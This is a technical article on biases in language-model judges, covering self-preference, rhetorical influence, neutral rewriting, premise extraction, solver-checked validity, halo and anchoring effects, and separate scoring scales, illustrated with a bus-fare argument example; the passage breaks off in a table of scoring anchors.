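Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, and gave a short reason for each answer. Each model then judged pairs made up of its own answer and another model's. Mahbub and Feng kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, so that they could separate harmless self-preference, where the judge chose its own correct answer, from harmful self-preference, where it chose its own wrong answer over a correct one. They showed each pair in both orders and discarded verdicts that changed with the order.

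The larger models were better judges overall but had more trouble with their own mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own answer in 73% of comparisons, although that answer was better in only 66%. Judges were more likely to favor a wrong answer if they could identify it as their own, with a correlation of 0.63.

The method that worked used a separate model to replace only two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Judges then recognized their own answers less often and chose the rival's correct answer more often. Mahbub and Feng repeated the test on four more judges, whose accuracy in these harmful cases rose by three to seven percentage points. Mistral Small's accuracy rose from 26.8% to 33.5%.

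Mahbub and Feng checked whether the synonyms had made the answers worse. Judges' preferences changed much less when the altered answers came from other models. Thirty human annotators also compared 500 answers before and after the swap, with five annotators per answer, and found no difference in quality.

A judge that is less attached to its own answers may also abandon them when they are right. Counting both kinds of case, overall accuracy changed by between −2.80 and +5.35 percentage points across the nine judges:

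| Judge | Change in overall accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +5.35 |
| Kimi-K2 | +2.34 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.49 |
| Llama-4-Scout | +0.49 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | +0.05 |
| Mistral Small | −0.26 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | −1.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −2.80 |

Six of the nine improved, and the average change was a gain of less than one point. DeepSeek-V3 got better at rejecting its own wrong answers but lost more by rejecting correct ones.

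Mahbub and Feng tested whether removing every difference in style would help more than swapping in two synonyms. They had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers would read as if the judge had written them. Judges instead became better at picking out their own answers and more likely to prefer them when those answers were wrong.

Mahbub and Feng attribute self-preference to more than one source. A judge can favor an answer because the style is familiar or because it agrees with the answer. Removing the difference in style left agreement, and a judge that had picked the wrong option tended to agree with its own choice. When the judge wrote the explanation for the rival's correct option, and the rival wrote one for the judge's wrong option, the three stronger judges moved toward the correct option. Their own style may still have influenced them, or they may have written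 better explanations.

The paraphrases could also be the cause. A model that disagrees with an answer might restate it less convincingly, and the judge would then compare its own unchanged answer with a weakened version of the other one. The results don't rule this out, and the main quality checks concerned the synonym swap rather than the paraphrases.

Later work suggests that much of what looks like self-preference is ordinary error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated Mahbub and Feng's setup with a control that replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B chose the other model's wrong answer about seven points more often than their own. Only Llama-4-Scout still favored its own, by 6.5 points. A judge that gets a question wrong apparently has trouble picking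 the right answer no matter who wrote the alternative, which fits the idea that content matters more than authorship. Roytburg and colleagues didn't retest DeepSeek-V3 as a judge.

However, some self-preference persists in recent models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rank one another's unlabeled answers to 620 clinical questions. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions out of eight.

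### Why a third model rewriting both texts is different

Neutral rewriting differs in two ways from the paraphrase that backfired. The judge doesn't do the rewriting, so its bias can't weaken one side's case at that stage. Both texts also go through the same process, so the judge doesn't compare the original wording of one with a reworded version of the other.

*Beyond the Surface* describes an experiment with both of these features. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote pairs of answers to everyday requests so that both had the same "attractive" or humorous style, and the two models that had written the answers judged them. The study measured self-preference as the rate at which a judge chose its own answers minus the rate at which a panel of other models chose them. In the attractive style, self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70-billion-parameter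 version. In the humorous style, it fell from 8.4 to 5.9 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The contrast with Mahbub and Feng may be partly due to the tasks. Everyday requests often have no single right answer, so a judge has less to disagree with than in a reading test. The evidence that the rewrites preserved meaning is also weak: a plot showing that the embeddings of one model's answers overlapped before and after rewriting.

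When people wrote the arguments, the judge has no answer of its own to favor, but it may still favor some conclusions. Removing the rhetoric doesn't remove this bias and may give it more influence. For example, a judge that favors free buses could be too lenient with a plain but invalid argument for them. The test set should therefore include valid arguments for conclusions the judge is likely to reject, and invalid ones for conclusions it is likely to accept.

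### A checking routine

The rewriter should come from a different model family than the judge and any models that wrote the arguments. This prevents the judge from reading everything in its own style, though it won't remove the polish that van Nuenen found in all three companies' models. Any model that checks the rewrites should ideally come from a third family, because a model that made a repair may also rate the repair as faithful.

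The easiest check can be done by a simple program that compares the numbers, names and limiting words ("every", "only", "some", "not", "may", "probably") in the original and the rewrite, and flags any difference. It would catch the "may" in the repaired bus-fare argument and the missing "perhaps" in the student's essay, but not the essay's reversed premise, because both versions contain "do not outweigh".

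To catch changes like that, someone has to compare the claims. A person or a model lists the claims in each text, leaving out the praise and imagery that the rewriter was allowed to delete, and asks two questions. If the original's claims are true, must the rewrite's be true? And if the rewrite's claims are true, must the original's be true? A faithful rewrite passes both tests, but many unfaithful ones pass one of them:

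| Change made by the rewriter | Original guarantees rewrite? | Rewrite guarantees original? |
|---|---|---|
| "Scrapped its fares" becomes "may have scrapped its fares" | Yes | No |
| A premise disappears | Yes | No |
| "Probably scrapped its fares" becomes "scrapped its fares" | No | Yes |
| An invented reference appears | No | Yes |

A check that looks only for made-up content asks the first question, so it would approve the repair at the start of this section.

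Checking that the claims match isn't quite enough, because a rewrite can relate the same claims differently. "Our city gained riders, so it scrapped its fares" and "our city gained riders because it scrapped its fares" contain the same two statements. In the first, the scrapping of fares is the conclusion, while in the second it is taken as given and explains the gain in riders. The check should also confirm that the rewrite has the same conclusion as the original and the same reasons for it.

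These comparisons depend on someone noticing the difference. Planting known flaws removes most of the guesswork, because the tester knows what to look for. The procedure is:

1. Take the test set of valid arguments and their invalid twins, and make sure that it covers several kinds of flaw, such as swapped clauses, circular reasoning, or a certain conclusion drawn from a premise that says "probably".
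2. Run all the texts through the rewriter, without telling it that some contain flaws.
3. Count the flaws that are still there, and any new ones in the valid arguments.

The survival rate is the share of planted flaws still present after the rewrite. It is best calculated separately for each kind of flaw, since a rewriter might preserve circular reasoning but soften every overconfident conclusion. There appears to be no published survival rate for neutral rewrites of everyday arguments.

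This test is easier for computer programs. Mahbub and Feng had a model restyle programs, ran each one before and after, and discarded the 2% whose output had changed. Arguments can't be run, so planted flaws are the nearest substitute.

The survival rate needed depends on how much faithful rewriting would reduce the judge's errors. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 20 of 100 invalid arguments in their original wording, and would approve only 12 if the rewrites were perfectly faithful. If the rewriter repairs 10 of them and the judge approves all 10, it will also approve about 11 of the other 90. The total is then 21, so a survival rate of 90% is too low for rewriting to have any benefit.

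A small test can't show that the rewriter's repair rate is very low. Even if every planted flaw survives, the true repair rate could still be as high as about 3/n, where n is the number of flaws planted (the usual upper limit at 95% confidence). With no repairs, 60 planted flaws give a limit of 5%, and 300 give a limit of 1%.

In everyday use, when the flaws are unknown, the program and the claim comparison are used to decide which rewrites to trust. A rewrite that fails can be retried, but the number of attempts should be limited, because repeated attempts will eventually produce an unfaithful rewrite that passes the checks. If none passes within the limit, the judge should read the original text with the baseline instruction about rhetoric. In pairwise judging, the judge should then read both texts in their original wording, because otherwise it would be comparing an ornate argument with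 a plain one.

Recording how often the rewriter fails, and on which texts, is useful. If it mostly fails on ornate arguments, the judge will read the originals in the cases where rhetoric is most likely to mislead it, and the average results will overstate how much the method protects it.

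## Extracting premises and conclusion before rating

A neutral rewrite puts an argument in plain words, but the judge still has to work out which statement is the conclusion, which statements are meant to support it, and whether they do. Structure-first prompting makes the judge list its answers before giving a rating. Mistakes in the list are then visible, and a separate model can rate the list without reading the original text.

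### The procedure

Applied to the ornate invalid bus-fare text, the procedure has six steps:

1. Find the conclusion, which is "our city scrapped its fares".
2. List the premises the author states, in the author's words. There are two: "every city that scrapped bus fares gained riders" and "our city gained riders".
3. List any implicit premises separately and label them as additions.
4. Test whether the conclusion follows, by looking for a possible case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. A city that kept its fares and opened a new line is such a case.
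5. Test whether each premise is true or plausible, with "cannot tell" as an allowed answer.
6. Rate the argument.

The conclusion is extracted first because a statement is a premise only in relation to something it supports. In *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis*, Heldring and Torres (2026) use one call to ask a model for the conclusion, then a second call to give it the text and that conclusion and ask for the premises.

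Heldring and Torres's prompt defines a conclusion as "a logical result of the relationship between the premises". This is unsuitable for a judge because it doesn't fit fallacious arguments. A model that takes the definition literally could pass over the author's real conclusion and pick a statement that does follow. Heldring and Torres want to measure how similar two arguments are, and their formal definition of an argument requires the premises to entail the conclusion, which excludes invalid arguments. A safer prompt would ask the model to find the statement that the author wants the reader to accept.

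Copying the author's words in step 2 makes the list easier to check. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) first has a model copy out the conclusion and the reasons verbatim. A simple program can then confirm that each quotation appears in the text, which catches invented premises but not missing ones.

Step 5 depends on how the premises work together. The two bus-fare premises are linked, meaning that neither supports the conclusion without the other. Suppose the author had instead written that the city scrapped its fares because the council voted to and because the ticket machines are gone. These are separate reasons, so if one is false the other still counts. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, define a group of premises that works together as a minimal support, a set S for a conclusion G such that

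S ⊢ G, and no proper subset S′ of S has S′ ⊢ G

where ⊢ means "entails". A false premise defeats only the groups that contain it. A judge that marks an argument down as unsound whenever any premise is false will therefore be too harsh on authors who give several independent reasons.

### One prompt or separate calls

The simplest version puts all six steps in one prompt. The original text is then still in the judge's context at step 6, and the judge's notes may repeat the author's appeals, as can happen with chain-of-thought prompting. In Weston and Sukhbaatar's tests, rewriting worked best when the original was no longer in the model's context.

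The alternative uses three calls. An extractor reads the text and lists its premises and conclusion, a checker compares the list with the text, and a rater sees only the list. Only this version keeps rhetoric out of the final step. The rater shouldn't receive the extractor's comments on the argument, because those may reflect the text's wording.

Rhetoric can still get through if the extractor lists it as a premise. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) found unnecessary premises, including rhetorical statements and paraphrases, in 48.3% of the reconstructions from an early version of their system. In the bus-fare text, the rhetoric most likely to be listed as a premise is the statement that an expert calls the reasoning unanswerable. The extractor therefore needs the same rules as a neutral rewriter about what to leave out.

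No published study appears to have measured a judge's sensitivity to rhetoric before and after reconstruction. The closest study, *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025), tested a one-prompt version for sensitivity to length and position. Four models from 2024 ranked the arguments in 19 online debates and in the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*. In one condition they ranked the arguments directly, and in another they first listed which arguments attacked or supported which others. The correct ranking came from a formula that scores each argument by the attacks on it and the support for it.

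Mapping the debate first raised the average correlation with the correct ranking from 0.11 to 0.32 on the online debates and from 0.11 to 0.31 on the play. Three worked examples raised it further, to 0.46 and 0.35. But without worked examples the models' maps were poor, with F1 scores of 0.31 and 0.36 (F1 combines the share of listed links that are right with the share of real links that are listed, and 1 is perfect). Some of the improvement may therefore have come from reasoning at length about the arguments rather than from the map. The study didn't test reasoning without a map, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

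Sanayei and colleagues also split the arguments in the online debates into four groups by length. With the plain instruction, the correlation ranged from 0.11 to 0.42 across the groups. With mapping and worked examples, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.69, so accuracy no longer depended much on length. They also split the arguments into four groups by position in the debate. There, the correlation ranged from −0.04 to 0.31 with the plain instruction and from 0.41 to 0.72 with mapping and worked examples, which is much higher but almost as uneven. These figures measure how accurately the models ranked arguments in each group, not whether they favored longer arguments. The formula also started every argument at the same strength, so a fallacy that nobody in the debate attacked would score well.

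Another way to shorten what the judge reads is to keep only the best-supported rationale for each answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can LLMs Really Judge?*, a study of debates between models, where judging tends to turn into majority voting as the transcript grows. The models were still susceptible to plausible misinformation on knowledge questions. On reasoning tasks they could pick out the right answer, but this ability was fragile. Removing clutter evidently doesn't give a judge the facts it needs for step 5. Selecting the best rationale also suits choosing between answers better than grading an essay, because an essay's grade should reflect its weak reasons too.

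### How often extraction goes wrong

When the rater sees only the list, an extraction error becomes a judging error. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, provide the most useful error rates. Their system identifies the statements that matter, finds the main conclusion, then works backward from it, asking at each step which statements support or attack the current one. They tested it with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on 42 short arguments from a textbook, where the textbook's author had already drawn the correct diagrams:

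| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Main conclusion identified | 92.5% |
| Statements in the textbook's diagram that the system found | 72.9% |
| Statements the system returned that were in the diagram | 80.3% |
| Links between premises and conclusions identified | 80.6% |

The figures for statements probably understate the system's performance, because it often merged two sentences that the textbook kept apart. The figure for links probably overstates its performance, because it excludes arguments where the system and the textbook shared fewer than two statements. Two people also rated the implicit premises, which averaged 2.86 out of 3.

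The system did far worse on student essays, which are longer. A simplified version scored an F1 of 33.0 out of 100 for finding statements, compared with 85.2 for an older model trained on this kind of task. A statement counted only if its boundaries exactly matched the annotators', which a prompted model is unlikely to achieve. But even when Pirozelli and colleagues supplied the correct statements, the system scored only 22.9 for finding the links between them, while the trained model scored 55.7 without that help. On abstracts of medical trials, which are shorter, the prompted system with the correct statements beat the trained model by 51.5 to 39.7. It is therefore better to split a long essay into pieces, with one reconstruction for each main claim.

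Misidentifying the conclusion does the most damage because every later step relies on it. Pirozelli and colleagues' system couldn't handle conclusions that the author left unstated, and it sometimes merged the conclusion with a premise. In a peer-review example from Ryu, Jang and colleagues, a reviewer argued that a method called ReAct was still a useful contribution, though slightly less impressive by itself because the best results came from combining it with another technique. A model asked to reconstruct the argument directly took the reviewer's opening remark, that the other technique often outperforms ReAct, as the conclusion. A rater who saw only that reconstruction would have assessed a different argument from the reviewer's.

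Pirozelli and colleagues also found that the extracted structure varied considerably from run to run, and they suggest generating several versions and keeping the most coherent. This is risky when a model is judging the argument, because the most coherent version of a bad argument may be the one the model has repaired. It is safer to compare the runs and send the text to a person if the extracted conclusions differ.

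### How charity can hide a fallacy

The harder problem is that a reconstruction can be too generous. Anyone can make the invalid bus-fare argument valid by adding one premise:

> Every city that scrapped bus fares gained riders. Our city gained riders. *Only cities that scrapped bus fares gained riders.* Therefore, our city scrapped its fares.

The added premise makes the argument valid. If only cities that scrapped their fares gained riders, and ours gained riders, then ours must have scrapped its fares. But the added premise is false, since new lines attract riders too. Because the error is now in a premise rather than the reasoning, a judge that rates only validity will give the argument full marks.

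Any argument with premises P and conclusion C becomes valid when the premise "if P, then C" is added. A verdict of "valid, once the missing premise is added" is therefore uninformative unless there are limits on what may be added. Ryu, Chu and colleagues add this conditional premise deliberately, following earlier work in informal logic, to put everyday arguments in a form that a computer can check.

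Ornate writing makes the problem worse because it gives the extractor more material for repairing the argument. An extractor that lists the expert's approval as a premise can add "if a leading expert calls an argument unanswerable, its conclusion is true", which makes the ornate version valid. The plain version can't be repaired this way, so the judge would show the rhetorical bias that the reconstruction was supposed to prevent.

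A judge that was forbidden to add premises would fail most of what people write, because people often leave premises out. "Our city scrapped its fares, so passengers no longer buy tickets" is a good argument, though it doesn't state that passengers don't buy tickets where there are no fares. In the 3,175 arguments that Ryu, Chu and colleagues reconstructed, a model classified an average of 41% of the premises as implicit. Many of the implicit premises in the printed examples are conditionals that join the author's reasons to the conclusion, so the figure partly reflects the requirement to make the arguments valid.

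### Keeping the fault visible

The remedy is to rate the argument twice, once with only the stated premises and once with the additions, and to assess the additions themselves:

| Argument | Follows from the stated premises? | Premise that would make it follow | Is that premise plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every city that scrapped bus fares gained riders; our city scrapped its fares; so our city gained riders | Yes | None needed | – |
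| Our city scrapped its fares; so passengers no longer buy tickets | No | Passengers don't buy tickets where there are no fares | Yes |
| Every city that scrapped bus fares gained riders; our city gained riders; so our city scrapped its fares | No | Only cities that scrapped bus fares gained riders | No |

The second and third arguments get the same strict rating, and all three get the same charitable rating. The last column distinguishes the harmless omission from the fallacy.

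A test of validity assumes that the author's stated premises are true, but it can't assume the same of premises the judge has added, or every argument would pass. An added premise should count in the argument's favor only if the audience could reasonably take it for granted.

One sign of a repair is that it makes the author's own reasons unnecessary. The conclusion follows from the "only" premise and "our city gained riders", without the author's first premise. An author relying on the "only" premise would have had no reason to mention that every city that scrapped fares gained riders. By contrast, the premise about tickets connects the author's stated reason to the conclusion.

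An added premise should also claim no more than the argument needs, because an overly broad one makes a reasonable argument look foolish. Ryu, Chu and colleagues give the example of an argument that likens abortion to contraception because both prevent a potential human being from developing. Their system's first reconstruction included a general rule covering anything that does so. The model checking it flagged that the rule would also apply to celibacy, which the author clearly didn't intend. The second reconstruction limited the premise to abortion and contraception.

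Instructions for the extractor might read:

> Quote the statement the author wants the reader to accept. Then quote each reason the author gives for it and number the reasons S1, S2 and so on. Keep words such as "every", "only" and "probably". Leave out imagery that is not offered as a reason, and any praise for the argument. List any unstated premises the author relies on separately as A1, A2 and so on, and word each one to claim no more than the argument needs. Do not add a premise just to make the conclusion follow. If the reasoning has a gap, describe it and leave it open.

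The rater then needs its own instructions:

> Suppose that S1, S2 and so on are true. Must the conclusion be true? If not, describe a possible case in which it is false. Answer again with the A premises included. Say how plausible each A premise is and why. An A premise supports the argument only if it is plausible. Then give your rating.

When an argument only aims to make its conclusion likely, the model instead judges how strongly the S premises support that conclusion. Step 4 is then to judge how common the counterexamples are, since one counterexample isn't enough to reject the argument.

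### Checking validity with a solver

A solver, a program that works out whether statements in formal logic are consistent, can take over step 4. A model first translates the list into symbols. If S(x) means that city x scrapped its fares, G(x) that it gained riders, and c is our city, the two bus-fare arguments become:

- invalid: ∀x (S(x) → G(x)), G(c), therefore S(c)
- valid: ∀x (S(x) → G(x)), S(c), therefore G(c)

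Here ∀x means "for every city x" and → means "if ... then". The solver searches for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. For the first argument it finds one, in which our city gained riders without scrapping its fares, so the argument is invalid. For the second, no such situation exists because true premises would contradict a false conclusion, so the argument is valid. The nurse and the expert don't affect either result.

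Wu and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary model judge on proofs that language models had written for logic problems. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp agreed with human experts on 71.5% of the proofs when it judged them itself, even though it had a reference solution. Agreement rose to 95.2%, without a reference solution, when the same model only translated the steps and a solver checked them. The best model judge in the comparison, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with the experts on 83.9%.

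The proofs were about stories that a model had generated from logical formulas, so the stories were easier to translate back into formulas than an essay would be. With everyday prose, the translation is the weak point. A model that writes "if and only if" where the author wrote "if" removes the fallacy from the bus-fare argument, and the solver will correctly report that the translated version is valid. Ryu, Chu and colleagues had an expert check 209 translations of premises and conclusions from everyday arguments, and 99.0% were correct. Those premises were already in a list, however, so the figure doesn't cover mistakes in making the list.

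### ReviewScore

Ryu, Jang and colleagues use a solver for a different purpose, to help find criticisms in peer reviews that rest on false premises about the paper. Their system reconstructs each criticism, then checks the reconstruction in two feedback loops. In the first, a solver checks whether the premises entail the conclusion, and if they don't, the model tries again. In the second, a model translates the formulas back into English and compares them with the original criticism. If they aren't faithful to it, the model reconstructs the criticism again using that feedback. The system stops after ten rounds if the reconstruction still hasn't passed both checks.

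The loops greatly improved the reconstructions:

| | Without the loops | With the loops |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, according to the solver | 89.5% | 100% |
| Faithfulness, rated by people from 1 to 5 | 2.91 | 4.47 |
| Passed both of the system's checks | 36.9% | 93.5% |

The perfect score for validity doesn't help a judge of validity, because when the solver finds an argument invalid, the system treats this as a mistake in the reconstruction, not as a fault in the argument. Given the bus-fare fallacy, it would keep prompting the model for a new version until the model added something like the "only" premise, and only the faithfulness check could reject that addition. This design makes sense for peer review, where the aim is to turn every weakness into a premise that someone can look up in the paper. A judge of validity should run the solver on the stated premises and record the first result.

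The solver can also cause the reconstruction to omit premises. One reviewer complained that a paper left two key questions unanswered. The final reconstruction included only one of these complaints as a premise, since one unanswered question was enough to prove that the paper "lacks insights on key questions". Ryu, Jang and colleagues counted this reconstruction as faithful, but the system would not check whether the second complaint was true.

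Whether reconstruction made the judging better is less clear. Fifteen graduate students spent 244 hours annotating reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their dataset has 422 criticisms with supporting reasons, which contain 1,748 premises. They scored each criticism as a whole for factual accuracy, then scored its premises. Models did the same, and the study measured their agreement with the students. In each cell below, the first figure is the F1 score for spotting misinformed items and the second is kappa, a measure of agreement on the five-point scale that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

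| Model | Criticism as a whole | Individual premises | Premises combined into one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 0.46 / 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 0.22 / 0.18 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.48 / 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.47 / 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 / 0.09 | 0.17 / 0.19 | 0.30 / 0.18 |

People and models agreed much more on premises than on whole criticisms, which shows that they agree more when the question is narrower. But each column compares the models with a different set of human labels, so the table doesn't show that reconstruction helped the models predict what people thought of the whole criticism. The results also leave out most of the harm that bad extraction would do in practice, because the students and the models rated premises from the same reconstructions, and the students skipped any criticism whose reconstruction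 they rated below 4 for faithfulness.

The final rise in F1, from individual premises to the combined score, is partly due to how the premises are combined. A criticism counts as misinformed if any of its premises is false, which makes misinformed items more common, and F1 tends to rise when the class being detected is more common. Kappa, for which the study used a weighted average of the premise scores, fell slightly at that step for three of the four models. Scoring each criticism with and without a reconstruction, and comparing both scores with the same human labels, would provide better evidence.

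Narrower questions are still valuable. The annotators' scores for whole criticisms diverged when a criticism mixed true and false premises, because each annotator privately decided which premises mattered most. Listing the premises makes that decision visible, so a reader who disagrees with the final score can see where they disagree.

### Everyday arguments and fallacies

Peer reviews are a narrow kind of argument. When Ryu, Chu and colleagues tried the *ReviewScore* system on debate handbooks, newspaper columns and similar texts, it turned 80.6% of inductive arguments, which generalize from examples, into deductive ones. It also failed on 81.6% of informal fallacies, such as hasty generalizations. (GPT-5.2 did the counting.)

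Their new system checks an argument for fallacies before reconstructing it. If it finds a formal fallacy, meaning that the argument's form is invalid, it skips the solver and leaves the argument invalid. One printed example has the same structure as the bus-fare fallacy: if there were no objective moral absolutes, cultures would disagree widely about morality; they do disagree widely; so there are no objective moral absolutes. The reconstruction keeps the faulty inference and doesn't add an "only if" to make the argument valid.

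Informal fallacies pass the solver, with the fault stated as a premise. For example, one argument against compulsory vaccination included a deliberately inserted appeal to authority, a remark attributed to the immunologist Anthony Fauci. The reconstruction lists the remark, followed by the premise that if Fauci said this, compulsory vaccination should be rejected. A rater who reads that premise by itself can easily see its fault.

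A model compared the faithfulness of the version that handles fallacies with that of the version without this feature. Excluding ties, the first won 74% of the comparisons on formal fallacies, 67% on informal ones and 56% on arguments with no fallacy. An expert who checked 120 similar judgments agreed with 89.2% of them.

The system decides whether an argument is fallacious from the original text, where ornate wording can hide a fallacy. If it misses the fallacy, it will treat the argument as one that ought to be valid and may repair it. The system can revise its decision after several failed attempts, but a successful repair ends the process first. A judge could avoid this problem by extracting the stated premises first and looking for fallacies only in that list.

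The full system may be unnecessary with a strong model. Given a single prompt, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting won 48.8% of the untied faithfulness comparisons against the full system running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The older *ReviewScore* system, running on the same Claude model, won 21.4%. Only 80.8% of GPT-5.2's reconstructions were valid, but that is a drawback only if every reconstruction must be valid.

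### Training a judge on reconstructions

Ryu, Chu and colleagues also used their reconstructions as training data. They took two small models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, trained them to reconstruct arguments, then trained them on seven tests of argument analysis. The tests included picking the correct implicit premise, judging legal arguments and answering logic questions from exams. For comparison, they replaced the reconstructions with other material or left that stage out. Averaged over the seven tests, the scores out of 100 were:

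| Material used before training on the tests | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 66.4 |
| The arguments without reconstructions | 64.9 | 65.0 |
| Unstructured analyses of the arguments | 63.0 | 64.4 |
| Reconstructions of artificial logic arguments | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Reconstructions of everyday arguments | 67.2 | 68.8 |

These are gains in judging, unlike the improvements in faithfulness. The comparison with unstructured analyses suggests that the premise-and-conclusion format helps. The quality of the reconstructions also mattered. In a test on four of the tasks, the gains were smaller when the reconstructions came from before the faithfulness feedback or from a weaker system.

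Much of the average gain comes from the legal test, where the smaller model rose from 47.2 to 58.5 and the larger one from 54.7 to 62.9. Without that test, the average gains are about 2.3 and 1.5 points. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a version of the smaller model already trained to follow instructions, scored 65.4 on the legal test without extra training. Training it on reconstructions lowered that score to 61.8, though it improved on five of the other six tests. A capable general model should therefore benefit less than the table suggests.

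The experiment doesn't compare the same judge with and without a written reconstruction, so it doesn't test structure-first prompting. Some of the seven tests are also based on which arguments people found more convincing, rather than which were better reasoned.

The training also left out fallacious arguments, because including them lowered the scores. Ryu, Chu and colleagues explain that most of the arguments in the tests contain no fallacies. The training data therefore includes thousands of arguments that end in a valid reconstruction and none that should stay invalid, which could make the model more likely to repair the bus-fare fallacy. Anyone who trains a judge on reconstructions should include fallacious arguments and test whether the judge leaves them unrepaired.

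## Scoring persuasiveness and validity separately

Even a judge that has listed an argument's premises and conclusion may have only one scale for rating it, so its score combines credit for eloquence with credit for reasoning. A second scale lets the judge record its response to style separately.

### An early test with GPT-4

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance* (not the 2026 study of safety judges with the same title), compared one scale with several. GPT-4 wrote answers to 40 general questions in 12 versions, some correct, some with factual errors and some in poor English, and each in a long and a short form. GPT-4 then compared the versions in pairs. It first gave one overall verdict per pair, and later answered separate queries about accuracy, helpfulness and language. Wu and Aji converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players:

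| Version of the answer | Overall | Accuracy only | Language only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 50 words | 1096 | 1158 | 1199 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1206 | 993 | 1200 |
| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1415 | 1120 | 1334 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 771 | 1018 | 560 |

When judged by a single overall verdict, the long answer with several errors outranked the short correct one. The ratings imply that the long answer would win about 65% of comparisons between the two. When judged on accuracy alone, the short correct answer would win about 72%.

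The bottom row shows that the separation was incomplete. The ungrammatical answer had no factual errors, and most of the penalty for its grammar moved to the language rating. But GPT-4 still rated the answer less accurate than a well-written one with a mistake. Some of that difference may be fair, because the definition of accuracy included logical consistency, which bad grammar can obscure.

These results are outdated because current judges are far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023. The design is still useful because it scores the same texts both on a single scale and on several scales.

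### The halo effect

The low accuracy rating for ungrammatical answers looks like a halo effect, in which one impression of a text affects every rating of it. A teacher who dislikes a pupil's handwriting may give lower marks for the pupil's reasoning. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites Thorndike's 1920 work on this effect in human raters as a reason to have model judges assess one criterion at a time.

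People who reason well may also write well, so correlated scores don't prove a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* therefore defines halo as the correlation between a judge's sub-scores beyond what the writers' real abilities explain. When judges marked Brazilian exam essays on five competencies in a single call, the sub-scores reflected a common impression of the essay. Scoring each competency in its own call halved the halo. It isn't clear whether model judges show more halo than trained examiners. The planned comparison suggested that they might, but a check using the same marking scheme for both found no credible difference.

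### One call or two

Asking for both scores in one call uses less compute, but each score can then affect the other. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured this by comparing scores from a single call with scores from separate calls. On a benchmark with three five-point scales, Qwen3-32B gave the same score both ways 70% of the time, and all three scores matched for only 41% of the texts. Changing the order of the criteria also changed verdicts.

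Repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation doesn't explain the mismatch. Some of it could still be ordinary sensitivity to the prompt, since Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording a judge's instructions changes its ratings. The mismatch also doesn't show which scores were better, but Wu and Aji have some evidence in favor of separate queries. When GPT-4 rated all three qualities in one prompt and was told to treat them independently, it rated the answer with one minor error as more accurate than the short correct answer (1221 to 1146). When it rated each quality in a separate query, the short correct answer scored higher on accuracy.

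Separate calls are therefore the safer choice, but a judge asked only about validity has no persuasiveness scale on which to record its response to style. Any improvement must come from the narrower question, so someone who only wants to know whether arguments are valid can skip the persuasiveness call.

Requesting both scores in a single call could make the validity score less sensitive to style, by giving the model a separate place to reward it, or more sensitive, through the halo effect. No study appears to have compared validity scores requested alone with those requested alongside a persuasiveness score. A simple way to test this would be to score the same plain and ornate texts both ways and compare how much the validity scores change with style.

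Another advantage of separate calls is that each can have its own input. The validity call can use a neutral rewrite or a list of premises, but the persuasiveness call needs the original text because its wording affects how persuasive it is.

If one call must produce both scores, the model should usually score validity first, because a high persuasiveness score could lead it to give a high validity score. Scoring validity first may instead pull the persuasiveness score toward the validity score, but that is less harmful if validity matters most.

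If persuasiveness and validity are scored in two calls, the prompt for the second shouldn't include the score from the first. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight judges score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, a note identified the text as a revision and gave it a previous score, picked at random from below 4. With the note, seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average, by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In a smaller test, neither chain-of-thought prompting nor a warning to disregard the note reduced the overall effect.

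The number itself may not have been the main cause. The note also implied that someone had already rejected the text, and in a closer look at selected cases, the size of the earlier score made little difference. The earlier and new scores also measured the same quality, so a persuasiveness score might influence a validity score less. But a validity judge doesn't need the persuasiveness score, so there is no reason to risk showing it.

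### Writing anchors for each scale

An anchor is a written description of what a score means. Without anchors, a judge may treat both scales as general measures of quality. These anchors are a starting point:

| Score | Persuasiveness: how far would this text move an undecided resident of the city toward the conclusion? | Validity: if the premises are true, does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|
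| 1 | It would move almost nobody, or would put readers off | The premises give no reason to believe the conclusion |
| 2 | It would make a few readers lean toward the conclusion | The premises give a weak reason; it is easy to think of ordinary cases where they are true and the conclusion is false |
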